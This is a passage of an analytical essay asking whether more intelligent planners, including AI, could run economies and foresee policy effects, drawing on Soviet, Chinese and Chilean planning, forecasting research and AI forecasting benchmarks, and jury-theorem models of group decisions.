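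Cleverer planners might not have stopped either. Mathias Dewatripont and Eric Maskin showed in 1995 that rescuing a failing project can be the right decision. Suppose a dam will cost 100 in total and be worth 80. The state should not start it. But if the manager says it will cost 60, the state will start it, and may learn the truth only after spending 50. Spending another 50 would then produce a dam worth 80, so the state should finish it. The manager knows this, which is why he understated the cost. A superhuman planner with a half-built dam would also finish it. It could do better only by spotting the false estimate at the start or by credibly threatening to abandon half-built dams.

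### Glushkov's network

In 1962 Viktor Glushkov, a computer scientist in Kyiv, proposed a national computer network to manage the whole Soviet economy, but the government never built it. Benjamin Peters, in *How Not to Network a Nation* (2016), describes a plan for a main centre in Moscow, up to 200 regional centres and as many as 20,000 local ones.

Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning* attributes the failure of Glushkov's network to its price, which it puts at over a trillion dollars in today's money. Glushkov argued that the network would pay for itself several times over, but the authorities did not believe him. Peters puts more weight on rivalry between ministries. The finance minister opposed the scheme at a decisive Politburo meeting in 1970, and the ministries then built separate systems that often could not exchange data. The two explanations are compatible, since a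 ministry that wants to protect its territory can object to the cost. If Peters is right, the ministries blocked the network partly because it would have let others see what they were doing. Even if the network had been built, its computers would have received the same padded requests as Gosplan's clerks.

### What Soviet growth figures can show

Soviet planning had some successes. Real output doubled between 1928 and 1937 while investment quadrupled, because the government held down consumption and moved workers and materials into heavy industry. After the Second World War, the government built nuclear and space industries in a fairly poor country. In the 1950s, output per head grew much faster than the world average.

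Soviet growth then slowed from 7.1% a year in 1966–70 to 5.1% in 1971–75 and 3.9% in 1976–80, by the official measure, which leaves out most services. Easterly and Fischer (1995), in *The Soviet Economic Decline*, found that Soviet growth from 1960 to 1989 was the worst in the world after allowing for investment and education. They attributed the slowdown mainly to the falling return on each extra machine, and only modestly to military spending. But Beare (2008), in *The Soviet Economic Decline Revisited*, found an error in their study that substantially changes its results, so the study's explanation is a weak basis for judging planning.

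Other economists tried to measure directly how much output the Soviet Union lost by putting labour and machines in the wrong places. The highest estimate in a summary quoted by the blog Nintil is 10%, which is surprisingly small for a system that allocated supplies by feel. This may be because such studies mostly compare quantities of recorded output, so they can miss the losses from making thick tubes that nobody wanted and from failing to invent new products.

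Even perfect growth figures would not isolate the effect of planning. The Soviet Union was also a dictatorship that imprisoned and shot many of its managers, kept its statistics secret and traded little with richer countries. It started poor and lost tens of millions of people in the Second World War. East and West Germany are a closer comparison because they shared a language, a history and much of their industry until 1945, but they also differed in political freedom and access to foreign trade. The most relevant comparison for superhuman planners would be between two equally planned economies whose planners differed greatly in intelligence, and no pair of countries fits that description.

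### China's grain quotas

The Chinese famine of 1959–61 killed between 16.5 million and 45 million people, more than any other famine in history. Grain production per head fell by about 15% in 1959, and the state raised the share of the harvest it took from the villages. Yet Meng, Qian and Yared (2015), in *The Institutional Causes of China’s Great Famine, 1959-1961*, calculate that the countryside as a whole had enough to eat. In the 19 provinces they studied, the 1959 harvest left rural people with an average of 2,329 calories a day after the state had taken its share. They estimate that people needed 804 calories a day to stay alive, averaged over adults and children. Millions could therefore starve only if some places had far less food than others.

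To find out which places, the economists needed figures for each province's harvest, and the government had exaggerated these during the Great Leap Forward, Mao's campaign of rapid industrialisation and collective farming. So they estimated harvests from temperature, rainfall, the suitability of the land, its area and the rural population, using a formula fitted to other years. They then compared the harvests with deaths in the following year:

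$$\ln(\text{deaths}_{p,t+1}) = \alpha \ln(\text{grain}_{p,t}) + \beta \ln(\text{grain}_{p,t})\, F_t + \text{controls}$$

Here *p* is the province, *t* the year, and *F* is 1 for the harvests of 1958 to 1960 and 0 otherwise. The controls include population, so the equation in effect compares provinces with different amounts of grain per head. In normal years grain made no difference to deaths (α is about −0.007). In the famine years β added 0.148, so a province with 10% more grain had about 1.4% more deaths. County data from the 1990 census show the same pattern, with unusually few survivors born around the famine in counties with good growing conditions.

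Meng and colleagues attribute this to how the state collected grain. Officials fixed each region's deliveries in advance and took a larger share from productive regions. In the researchers' example, regions A and B and a city each need 100 tonnes of food. In one year out of five, every harvest falls by a fifth. The government fixes deliveries so that everyone can expect the same amount on average.

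| Tonnes (rounded) | Region A | Region B | City |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected harvest | 240 | 163 | 0 |
| Fixed delivery | gives 106 | gives 29 | receives 134 |
| Good year: harvest | 250 | 170 | 0 |
| Good year: food left | 144 | 141 | 134 |
| Bad year: harvest | 200 | 136 | 0 |
| Bad year: food left | 94 | 107 | 134 |

In a bad year the best farmland goes hungry, although the country has 336 tonnes and could give everyone 112.

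In China the expected harvest was also out of date. Officials often took more than a year to verify a harvest, so they set targets from output two or more years earlier. The economists approximated the government's forecast by taking output from two years before and adding two years of growth at the recent average rate *g*:

$$\hat{P}_t = (1+g)^2\, P_{t-2}$$

Death rates rose as actual harvests fell further below this forecast. When the economists set the gap to zero everywhere in their model, 32% to 43% of the famine deaths disappeared. They call this a crude estimate. It cannot separate the harm of taking too much grain from the harm of sending relief too late, and it leaves out the cities, which would have received less grain. By this estimate, more than half of the deaths had other causes, such as the zeal of ambitious provincial leaders.

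The government had reason to ignore current harvest reports, because local leaders under-reported to keep grain for their villages and over-reported to impress their superiors. Setting quotas without using this year's report removes the incentive to lie in it, but also prevents the planner from reacting to a bad harvest.

A better reasoner with independent evidence could have escaped this dilemma. The weather records existed at the time, and the economists' formula explains 93% of the variation in output. But much of that is probably because large provinces grow more grain, and the formula could not account for how many farmers the government had sent to make steel. A planner with satellite images would have known much more. But evidence helps only if those in power believe it. In July 1959 the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, warned his colleagues about the risk of famine. Mao dismissed him,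 and the state collected more grain than before. It began a systematic response only in the summer of 1960, and in 1961 it sent large amounts of grain back to the villages, using up 30 million tonnes of reserves.

After the famine, China kept its rigid quotas but made them much smaller. The state's share of the harvest fell from almost 30% in 1960 to about 10% by 1965. Planners still made mistakes, but villages now had enough spare grain to survive them.

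### Chile's telex machines

Salvador Allende's government in Chile nationalised hundreds of companies after 1970, and in 1971 it asked the British management theorist Stafford Beer to help run them. Eden Medina's history *Cybernetic Revolutionaries* (2011) describes the result, Project Cybersyn. Each day, factories telexed a few figures, such as output, energy use and absences, to a computer in Santiago.

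Beer wanted three numbers for each activity: its current level, the level a plant could reach with its present resources, and the level it could reach without bottlenecks. If these were 60, 80 and 100 tonnes, productivity was 60/80, or 75%, and performance was 60/100, or 60%. The software looked for unusual changes in such ratios. It alerted the factory first and told higher officials only if the problem lasted too long.

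Cybersyn worked more like an alarm system than a planner and never calculated who should get what, although Cosmos Institute presents it as a version of Lange's idea of solving the economy's equations on a computer. Its designers also built an economic simulator, which did not guide policy, and a control room, which remained a prototype. The telex network was the most useful part. When truck owners went on strike in October 1972, the government used it to find out where food and fuel were short and to direct about 200 trucks that were still running.

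A military coup ended Chile's Project Cybersyn in September 1973, so nobody knows how it would have affected output. In its one real test, the project helped the government by speeding up messages, but its more sophisticated software was still unfinished.

### Forests that were easy to count

In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James Scott described a different danger, that officials will change a society to match their simplified version of it. A government has to simplify a society before it can administer it, for example by giving people surnames and mapping who owns which field. Scott called this making society "legible".

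Scott's main example is forestry in Prussia and Saxony. In the late eighteenth century, officials there wanted to know how much timber a forest would yield. They developed tables for a standard tree, then planted forests to fit the tables, with rows of Norway spruce of the same age and no undergrowth. The first generation grew very well, partly because it drew on the rich soil left by the old mixed forest. Yields often dropped in the second generation, up to a century later, and Scott cites an estimated loss of 20% to 30%. Villagers were worse off much sooner, because the old forest had given them firewood, grazing, food and medicine, none of which appeared in the tables.

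Greater intelligence would have helped with only one of these losses. A brilliant forester might have suspected that the soil needed the undergrowth, although nobody had the data and an experiment with trees takes decades. The villagers' loss came from the state's desire for timber and money rather than from a miscalculation. A smarter planner with the same objective would also have cleared the undergrowth if they saw no effect on the timber.

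Scott tells a similar story about Tanzania, whose government moved at least five million people into planned villages in the 1970s. Officials liked villages in straight lines along roads, where they could reach people easily, but many farmers ended up far from their fields and on land they did not know. Scott accepts that a state needs simplification to vaccinate people or feed them in a famine. He thinks the worst disasters also require officials with excessive faith in their own designs, a government willing to use force, and a society too weak to resist. A superhuman planner might well have better grounds for confidence than those officials did, but it could also make resistance harder.

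### American war production

Planning has a much better record in wartime. The CIA noted in a declassified report on the Soviet system that the United States replaced its usual methods with direct allocation of vital materials during the Second World War. American factories stopped making civilian cars in February 1942. By 1944 they were building over 96,000 aircraft a year, and the war took about two fifths of national output.

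At first the War Production Board gave orders priority ratings, but the armed forces put top ratings on so many orders that the ratings stopped meaning much. From 1943 the board used the Controlled Materials Plan instead. It allocated just three metals, steel, copper and aluminium, to the army, the navy and other large users, which divided them among their contractors. Private companies decided how to build a bomber and bought many of their other supplies themselves.

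Better reasoning at the centre made a clear difference in one case. In 1942 the economists Simon Kuznets and Robert Nathan used the new national income statistics to work out how much the United States could produce. They concluded that the military's programme for 1943 was impossible, and that attempting it would leave half-finished factories and tanks without engines. The army's head of supply was furious, but after months of argument the military cut the programme from about $93 billion to about $80 billion. Stalin had purged the planners who made a similar argument to him in 1929.

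War also makes planning easier. Nearly everyone wanted to win, and the government was the only customer for tanks, so it did not need to discover what millions of people would pay for them. Planners could start from pre-war prices, as Mises had expected of a new socialist state, and had to rely on them for only four years. The economic historian Robert Higgs adds that official figures exaggerate the wartime boom, because they value weapons at prices that no market had set, while civilians had to manage with less. The aircraft were still real, but wartime success is poor evidence that the same board could have planned a peacetime economy.

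### Why firms plan

Market economies contain a great deal of planning even in peacetime. In *The Nature of the Firm* (1937) the British economist Ronald Coase asked why so many people follow a manager's orders at work if prices coordinate people so well. He answered that using a market has costs. A baker who hired a different driver for every delivery would have to find one, agree a price and settle any disputes each time, so she employs one and tells him where to go. But as a firm grows, its managers make more mistakes. Coase concluded that a firm will expand until organising one more transaction internally costs as much as carrying it out on the market. This gives a rough answer to the question, which Hayek left open, of how much decentralisation is best.

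Herbert Simon, an economist and pioneer of AI, thought that his colleagues underestimated how much economic activity takes place inside firms. In *Organizations and Markets* (1991), he imagined a visitor from Mars with a telescope that showed firms as green areas and market transactions as red lines between them. Most of the picture would be green. Simon suggested that the visitor would be surprised to hear people call this a market economy.

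Leigh Phillips and Michal Rozworski, two socialist writers, build on this in *The People's Republic of Walmart* (2019). They compare Walmart to a planned economy the size of Sweden's or Switzerland's, though this overstates Walmart's size because a shop's sales include the value of goods that other companies made. Walmart's departments do not trade with one another. Tills record every sale, the company shares these figures with its suppliers, and central systems decide what to send to each store. They contrast this with Sears, whose chairman, Eddie Lampert, split it into some 30 units that competed with each other for money and advertising space. Sears filed for bankruptcy in 2018, though it had been losing customers long before he took over.

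Walmart shows that a central system can manage an enormous flow of goods, and a better reasoner would probably manage it better. The company has a simple objective, profit, and its sales records, which are hard to fake, show most of what it needs to know about what customers want. Much of the remaining work is calculation, which intelligence helps with.

The example is less useful as a model for a whole economy because, as Mises argued in 1920, a company takes its prices from the markets around it. When Walmart decides whether to stock a toaster, it knows what the maker charges, what its rivals charge and what warehouse space costs. In 2016 it announced that it would close 269 stores. Its managers could judge a store by comparing what customers spent there with the cost of rent, wages and stock, and they had to care about the result because Walmart can go bankrupt. The Soviet officials who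 kept the cement works open faced no such test. If Walmart bought every other company in the world, it would have to calculate those prices itself, and customers who disliked the results would have nowhere else to shop.

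## How well can experts, or better reasoners, foresee the effects of a policy?

The longer a decision's effects take to appear, and the harder they are to undo, the more the decision depends on a forecast. Walmart finds out within weeks whether a toaster sells, and can stop ordering it if it doesn't. A city that builds a hospital may need years to learn whether nurses will commute to it and whether the old clinic will lose its doctors, and by then it has already spent the money.

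### Why forecasts fail

Researchers often grade a forecast by its Brier score, the squared gap between the probability the forecaster gave and what happened (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it didn't). Low scores are good, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25. If the available evidence gives an event a probability *q* and the forecaster says *f*, the score to expect is

$$(f-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

Suppose the evidence supports a 70% chance that a new bus line will cover its costs. Forecasts can be graded by the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if it happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower is better. A forecaster who says 90% has an expected score of 0.25, the same as someone who says 50% about everything. Of that 0.25, 0.04 comes from the forecaster's misjudgment and 0.21 from uncertainty that the evidence doesn't resolve. A perfect reasoner with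 the same evidence would say 70% and still have an expected score of 0.21.

More data can shrink the second term. If a survey of commuters could separate the lines with a 95% chance from those with a 5% chance, the perfect reasoner's score would fall to about 0.05. A clever forecaster may think of the survey, but someone still has to carry it out.

Some uncertainty remains even with all the data anyone could collect, because small errors can grow, as Amodei pointed out about chaotic systems. If an error doubles every week, an initial error *e* reaches the largest tolerable size *E* after

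$$t = \log_2(E/e)$$

weeks. Measuring the starting point a thousand times more exactly adds log₂ 1,000, or about ten weeks, to the useful life of the forecast. An epidemic whose cases double every week is like this at the start, since an official who overlooks one case today will be wrong by about a thousand cases ten weeks later.

People can also react to the forecast itself. Suppose that 80% of drivers would use a new bridge if nobody published a forecast, and that every 10 points in the published forecast deters 5% of all drivers. If the city announces 80%, only 40% will come. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954) that a forecaster who knows how people will react can often find a figure that comes true anyway, in this case about 53%. But such a figure may not exist if the reaction has sudden jumps. If all drivers avoid the bridge when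 the forecast is above 50% and use it otherwise, any public forecast will be wrong, however good the forecaster. People respond to policies as well as to forecasts, which is the point of the Lucas critique.

### Experts and superforecasters

Tim Harford recounts in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (2026) that in the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed eminent analysts disagreeing fundamentally about how the cold war was going, and wondered what the word "expert" meant. Tetlock studied the question for about two decades. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he collected over 80,000 probability estimates from 284 people who made a living by commenting or advising on politics and economics. A typical question offered three possible futures, such as more economic growth, less, or about the same.

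On average, the experts Tetlock studied were roughly as accurate as someone who gave every possible outcome the same chance. He found no area in which they clearly beat the simple rule that recent trends will continue, and formal statistical models did better still. Events that the experts called impossible, or nearly so, happened about 15% of the time, and more than a quarter of the events they called sure things did not happen. They were barely more accurate in their own specialities than in other people's. Experts who drew on many ideas did better than those who explained everything with one big theory.

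These results show that professional standing is a poor sign of forecasting skill, not that skill is useless. From 2011 to 2015 Tetlock and his colleagues ran the Good Judgment Project, which competed in a forecasting tournament funded by an American intelligence research agency. Thousands of volunteers answered questions such as whether a country would leave the eurozone by a certain date. The researchers assigned people at random to training or to teams. According to *Superforecasting* (2015), by Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner, about an hour of training made people roughly 10% more accurate over the following year, and teams were 23% more accurate than individuals.

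The researchers also picked out the best 2% of forecasters, whom they called superforecasters, and most of them stayed near the top in later years. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* reports that, on these questions, superforecasters looking 300 days ahead were more accurate than ordinary participants looking 100 days ahead.

Intelligence accounted for part of the superforecasters' advantage. The ordinary volunteers scored higher on intelligence tests than about 70% of the population, and the superforecasters scored higher than about 80%. But Tetlock and Gardner found that a commitment to revising one's beliefs and improving oneself predicted who became a superforecaster about three times as well as intelligence did. Nearly all the volunteers were fairly intelligent, so the comparison probably understates how much intelligence matters across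 the whole population. It also isn't evidence about minds far beyond the human range.

### Predicting families and societies

A tournament with far more data about each case gave a discouraging result. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*, a 2020 paper by the sociologist Matthew Salganik and colleagues, describes how 160 teams used data from the Fragile Families study, which had followed thousands of American children since birth, many of them born to unmarried parents. The teams received 12,942 variables on 4,242 families, covering the years from the child's birth to age nine. They also received six outcomes at age 15 for half of the families, including school grades, eviction, and whether a parent had lost a job, and had to predict the same outcomes for the other half.

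The organisers scored them by

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum (y_i - \bar{y})^2}$$

where *y* is the true outcome for a family, *ŷ* the prediction, and *ȳ* the average among the families whose outcomes the teams had seen. A perfect prediction scores 1, and predicting the average for everybody scores about 0. The best entries got about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. Even a score of 0.2 makes the typical miss only about a tenth smaller than predicting the average would. A simple model with four variables, chosen by an expert, did nearly as well as the best entries.

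Poor reasoning probably doesn't explain the errors, because the teams used very different methods and mostly misjudged the same families. Their predictions were closer to one another than to the truth. To find out what the data had missed, Ian Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families for *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (2024). They found that some causes, such as events after the child turned nine, could not have been in the data. The survey had never asked about other causes, or had measured them badly. They also pointed out that a few thousand families are too few for an algorithm to learn complicated patterns. A better reasoner might have found somewhat more in the same data, but could not have learned from it about later events, such as a death in the family.

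Planners often need to predict only averages, which is easier than predicting individual cases. An insurer can predict roughly how many houses will burn down without knowing which ones. Igor Grossmann and colleagues tested social scientists on averages in *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (2023). In May 2020 they gave 86 teams past data on matters such as life satisfaction, political polarisation and racial bias in the United States, and asked for monthly forecasts for the next year. A second round drew 120 teams. On average, the scientists were no more accurate than simple statistical rules, such as assuming the historical average, or the combined guesses of 802 members of the public.

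The year began with a pandemic, which makes it an unusually hard test, but the simple rules were tested on the same year and used no information about the pandemic. Scientists did better if they had worked on the subject, came from several disciplines, and used simple models based on past data.

### AI against the best human forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench compares the forecasts of AI systems with those of people. *A Dynamic Benchmark of AI Forecasting Capabilities* (2024) reported that the best models were only about as good as the median forecast of ordinary members of the public. By October 2025, that public median had fallen from second place to 22nd, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable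 from superforecasters.

AI has done best on questions that the benchmark generates from data series such as share prices and economic statistics. On an early leaderboard, 17 systems ranked above superforecasters on these questions, where it helps to look up a lot of data. Other questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on what will happen, and are often about one-off events. On these, a system from the company Cassi AI ranked slightly above the superforecasters, but the margin was small enough to be luck.

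Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the comparison in ForecastBench. The company sells superforecasters' services, so it has a financial interest in the result, but its criticism of the design is fair. The superforecasters in ForecastBench made their forecasts only once, in July 2024, and worked mostly alone, although much of their accuracy comes from working in teams and updating their forecasts often.

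ForecastBench shows participants the market price for each market question. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, found that 442 of 527 entries did significantly worse than that price. None reliably beat it after he corrected for the number of comparisons, though Cassi and the superforecasters came closest. The benchmark's baseline models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, on an index where always answering 50% scores 50 and copying the price scores 70.9. Much of the models' apparent skill on these questions therefore came from the scattered information of human traders.

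Metaculus, a forecasting platform, compares bots with professional forecasters in live tournaments and hides the professionals' forecasts from the bots. It scores a team of the ten best bots against ten professionals, where zero is a tie and a negative score means the bots lost. The bots scored −20.0 in the second quarter of 2025, −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 in summer 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) describes the summer gap as far too small to be significant, though four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. In the spring tournament, Metaculus found that the bots did worse than the professionals on yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions and better on numerical ones, but only 21 of the shared questions were numerical.

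In September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup, an open competition, for the first time. Other AIs came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

All of this evidence concerns fairly short horizons. The spring tournament, for example, covered only events between January and May. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that it remains open whether the same accuracy carries over to distant and loosely defined questions. A city deciding on a hospital needs to know about the next thirty years, and no AI system has a thirty-year track record.

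The AI systems have improved partly by gathering more data, not just by reasoning better. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a forecaster who works with the AI firm Preseen writes that its system can do in half an hour research that would take him a week. For one question, it read Ethiopian election results in Amharic from the election board's PDF files. He once believed AI would lack the judgment people acquire by living in the world, but now thinks human forecasters often use judgment only because a full analysis would take too long.

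How much more AI forecasting can improve depends on how much of the remaining error is irreducible. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) says that there is a limit to how predictable social systems are, but that nobody knows what it is. One argument for a low limit is that prediction markets in a 2010 study beat simple statistical models of sports results and box office receipts by only 3% to 6%.

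Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* replies that leagues deliberately make sport unpredictable by evening out the teams. In the sports data, markets beat a constant 50% forecast by 0.04 Brier points, while Metaculus professionals, who mostly answer geopolitical questions, beat it by 0.13. The post gives about a 70% chance that AI will far surpass the best humans. The comparison shows that sport is a bad guide to politics, but the professionals' success doesn't show how much predictable structure is left for an AI to find.

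### Forecasting what a policy would do

Most of these tournaments test forecasts of what will happen, but someone choosing a policy needs to know what would happen under each option, which can be a different question. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* gives the example of asking whether the economy will do badly if the Democrats win an election. The answer might be yes only because a bad economy helped them win as the opposition party and then continued. The forecast would be accurate, but it wouldn't show whether electing Democrats harms the economy.

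About a year before that article, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on "if" questions than on ordinary ones. Researchers there believe AI has improved since but is still behind superforecasters. They are now testing forecasts in Freeciv, a computer game about building civilisations, because they can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what difference it makes, which is impossible with a real country.

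Experiments offer another way to check causal forecasts. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, gave AI models the plans that economists had registered before running their studies, and asked how large the effects would be. The findings became public only after the cut-off dates of the models' training data. The newest model's median error was 0.053 standard deviations, compared with 0.082 for a benchmark that guessed the average effect in the other papers. On an exam with a standard deviation of 20 marks, those errors would be about 1.1 and 1.6 marks.

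The models also estimated their uncertainty well. Vivalt asked for ranges that should contain the true result 80% of the time, and for five of the six models, the ranges contained it between 75% and 83% of the time. By comparison, Tetlock's experts were wrong about more than a quarter of the things they were sure of.

This is the best evidence so far that AI can foresee the effects of a policy, but nearly all of the studies were randomised trials with detailed plans, which may be the easiest kind to predict. A trial also leaves the rest of society almost unchanged, so predicting its result doesn't require foreseeing the side effects of adopting the policy widely. In the 1980s an experiment in Tennessee showed that children learn more in small classes. When California cut class sizes statewide in 1996, its schools suddenly needed thousands more teachers, and many of the new ones were inexperienced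 or lacked full credentials. Economists later found that this offset part of the benefit.

### Forecasts of AI

Forecasters have done badly at predicting AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, AI researchers underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July.

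Todd expected AI to reach 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. Most forecasters expected less, but AI had reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey, over 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an open problem on the level of the million-dollar Millennium Prize problems. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. He had put the chance of that by the end of 2027 at 7%.

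Nearly all of these misses come from one surprise, that AI progress sped up after 2024 and stayed fast, so they are less independent than they look. Good forecasters will occasionally be badly wrong about one big thing, but some specialists suspect a flaw in the method. Superforecasters usually start from how often something has happened before and adjust slightly. Astral Codex Ten suggests that this works worse for AI than reasoning from one big idea, that models improve steadily as companies make them larger, although Tetlock had found that people with one big idea were usually the worst forecasters. AI systems made the same mistake as the human superforecasters.

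Most forecasters, including Todd, were right that AI would not yet have large effects on economic growth or employment. They misjudged the technology itself much more than its economic effects so far. This may not reassure a planner considering something unprecedented, who would also have no past cases to start from.

### Lindblom and small steps

In *The Science of "Muddling Through"* (1959), the American political scientist Charles Lindblom argued that nobody could use the textbook method of policymaking on a complicated problem. That method requires an official to rank all the relevant values, list every possible policy, work out all the consequences and pick the best. Officials instead compare a few policies that differ slightly from the present one, try one, and change it again when they see what happens. Lindblom defended this as sensible, because an official who takes a small step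 can learn from what similar steps did in the past and can correct a mistake before it does much damage.

Lindblom's advice reduces the need for forecasting, but it depends on feedback arriving in time. The German foresters in Scott's history could have planted spruce one field at a time and still not noticed the worn-out soil for decades. The political scientist Yehezkel Dror objected in 1964 that small changes make sense only if present policy is roughly satisfactory and the problem is not changing fast. Paul Schulman argued in 1975 that some projects, such as the American space programme, achieve nothing below a certain size. Sweden could not have switched gradually from driving on the left to driving on the right, so the whole country switched on one morning in September 1967.

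Lindblom answered in *Still Muddling, Not Yet Through* (1979) that a quick series of small changes can transform a society faster than rare, sweeping reforms, which opponents usually block. This is a good reply for taxes or schools, where a government can adjust the policy every year, but not for a moon landing.

Where a policy can be large or small, the economist William Brainard worked out in 1967 how the best size depends on the forecast. Suppose a city wants to cut traffic by 20% with a congestion charge, and expects each pound of the charge to cut it by 2 percentage points. If it were certain of this, it would charge £10. If *a* is the expected effect per pound, σ the standard deviation of that estimate, and *T* the target, the charge that minimises the expected squared miss is

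$$x = \frac{aT}{a^2 + \sigma^2}$$

If σ is 2 points, so that the charge may well do nothing or work twice as well as expected, the city should charge £5. The best charge rises to £8 if σ is 1, and to about £9.40 if σ is 0.5. Better forecasts therefore justify larger steps, as long as the forecaster knows how accurate they are. A city that believes σ is 0.5 when it is really 2 will charge £9.40 instead of £5. Its expected squared miss is then 356, compared with 200 for the right charge and 400 for no charge, so overconfidence loses most of the benefit.

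The city can also charge £2 for six months and count the cars, which improves its estimate in a way that more analysis of the old data could not. A superhuman reasoner would probably learn more from each trial and so need fewer of them before taking a large step. The city could test the hospital by opening a temporary clinic by the river and seeing who comes, although this would not show whether families will move house to be near a hospital.

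## Do groups of more intelligent members decide better?

A city council normally settles a question like the hospital's site by voting, not by following whichever member forecasts best. In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet worked out how often such a vote picks the right answer. His result, now known as the Condorcet jury theorem, assumes that there is a right answer, that each voter finds it with probability *p*, and that the voters' mistakes are independent. With an odd number *n* of voters, the chance that the majority is right is

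$$P_n = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

If each voter is right 60% of the time, a majority vote among 11 is right 75% of the time and a majority vote among 101 is right 98% of the time. Ability matters too, since a majority vote among 11 is right 92% of the time if each voter is right 70% of the time. But if each voter is right only 40% of the time, a majority vote among 101 is right just 2% of the time.

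All this depends on the voters judging independently. If all 101 voters rely on the same flood map, they are all right or all wrong together, and the majority is right only 60% of the time. If they instead copy the same newspaper on half of all questions and judge for themselves on the other half, and each voter is right 60% of the time either way, the majority is right 79% of the time. Adding more voters cannot raise that above 80%.

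A council can also give more capable members more votes. If an engineer is right 90% of the time, her support for a site multiplies the odds in its favour by 9, while support from a member who is right 60% of the time multiplies them by 1.5. If five such members all disagree with her, they lower the odds by a factor of 1.5⁵, or about 7.6, so the council should still follow her. It should overrule her if six disagree, because 1.5⁶ is about 11.4. This again assumes that the members don't share their mistakes, and that the council knows how often each of them is right.

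### Does diversity beat ability?

The most able candidates for a committee may have similar training and make similar mistakes. Hong and Page (2004) argued that a diverse group can therefore beat a group of the best individuals. Their article, *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, describes a simulation with 2,000 points arranged in a circle, each with a random value. Each searcher looks for high values using a list of three different numbers from 1 to 20. One with the list 12, 4, 13 looks 12 places ahead and moves there if the value is higher, then tries 4 places ahead, then 13, and repeats the list until none of the three steps helps. Another member of the group then carries on from that point. Groups of ten searchers picked at random from the 6,840 possible ones found higher values, on average, than a group of the ten that did best alone.

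The mathematician Abigail Thompson repeated the simulation and got the same result, but she disputed what it meant. In the run she describes in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the ten best searchers included three that used the same steps (6, 10 and 17) in different orders. Together, the ten best used only 10 of the 20 possible step lengths, while ten random searchers used 19. A group gets stuck at a point only if none of its steps leads to a higher value. With random values, this happens at about one point in 11 for the best group and one in 20 for the random group.

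Hong and Page measured diversity by counting the positions in which two lists differ, so they treated 10, 6, 17 and 17, 10, 6 as completely different. Thompson built groups that were as diverse as possible by this measure, but these groups did worse than the median of 200 random groups. She concluded that randomness, not diversity, had helped. The step lengths suggest that covering different possibilities did help, but that Hong and Page's measure did not capture that coverage.

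Hong and Page also proved a theorem, which Page later summarised as "diversity trumps ability". Thompson showed that it needs an extra assumption, that no two points have the same value. With that added, its main assumptions are:

1. Every searcher working alone sometimes fails to find the best point.
2. Wherever one searcher gets stuck below the best point, some other searcher can improve on the result.
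3. One searcher is better than all the others.
4. Several copies of a searcher do no better than one.

Suppose there are six kinds of searcher, and we pick each searcher's kind by throwing a die. A group of fifty picked this way will almost certainly include all six kinds, so together they always find the best point. If we instead pick 10,000 searchers this way and keep the best fifty, we will almost certainly get fifty copies of the best searcher, which sometimes fails. Thompson objects that this conclusion follows almost immediately from the assumptions, and that it is no use to an employer, who cannot choose fifty people from six applicants.

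Philosophers and mathematicians still argue about whether diverse groups can outperform groups of more able members. *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy* (2017) calls Abigail Thompson's criticisms of the Hong-Page theorem incorrect, misleading or irrelevant, though it accepts her point about randomness. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) changes the theorem's assumptions and proves that "ability trumps diversity". *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* replicated the models and concluded that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that these models give no reliable evidence of when it does.

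The theorem also assumes that everyone can tell which of two solutions is better. This is reasonable for an engineering team that can test its designs, because if one member has an unusual idea that works better, the others can confirm it by testing. A council choosing a hospital site cannot check the answer, so the member with the best idea may be outvoted.

### Many copies of one AI

Employers can run thousands of copies of an AI model and divide work among them. Thompson remarks that ten copies of an algorithm set to paint a house would paint the same wall ten times, but someone could tell each copy which wall to paint. The copies are much less useful for checking one another. If a model is wrong about 5% of questions and all its copies share the error, a majority vote among a million copies is still wrong 5% of the time, while one among 101 independent amateurs who are each right 60%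 of the time would be wrong only 2% of the time. Copies do vary somewhat because models choose their words partly at random, but this variation does not correct a mistake that the model makes nearly every time.

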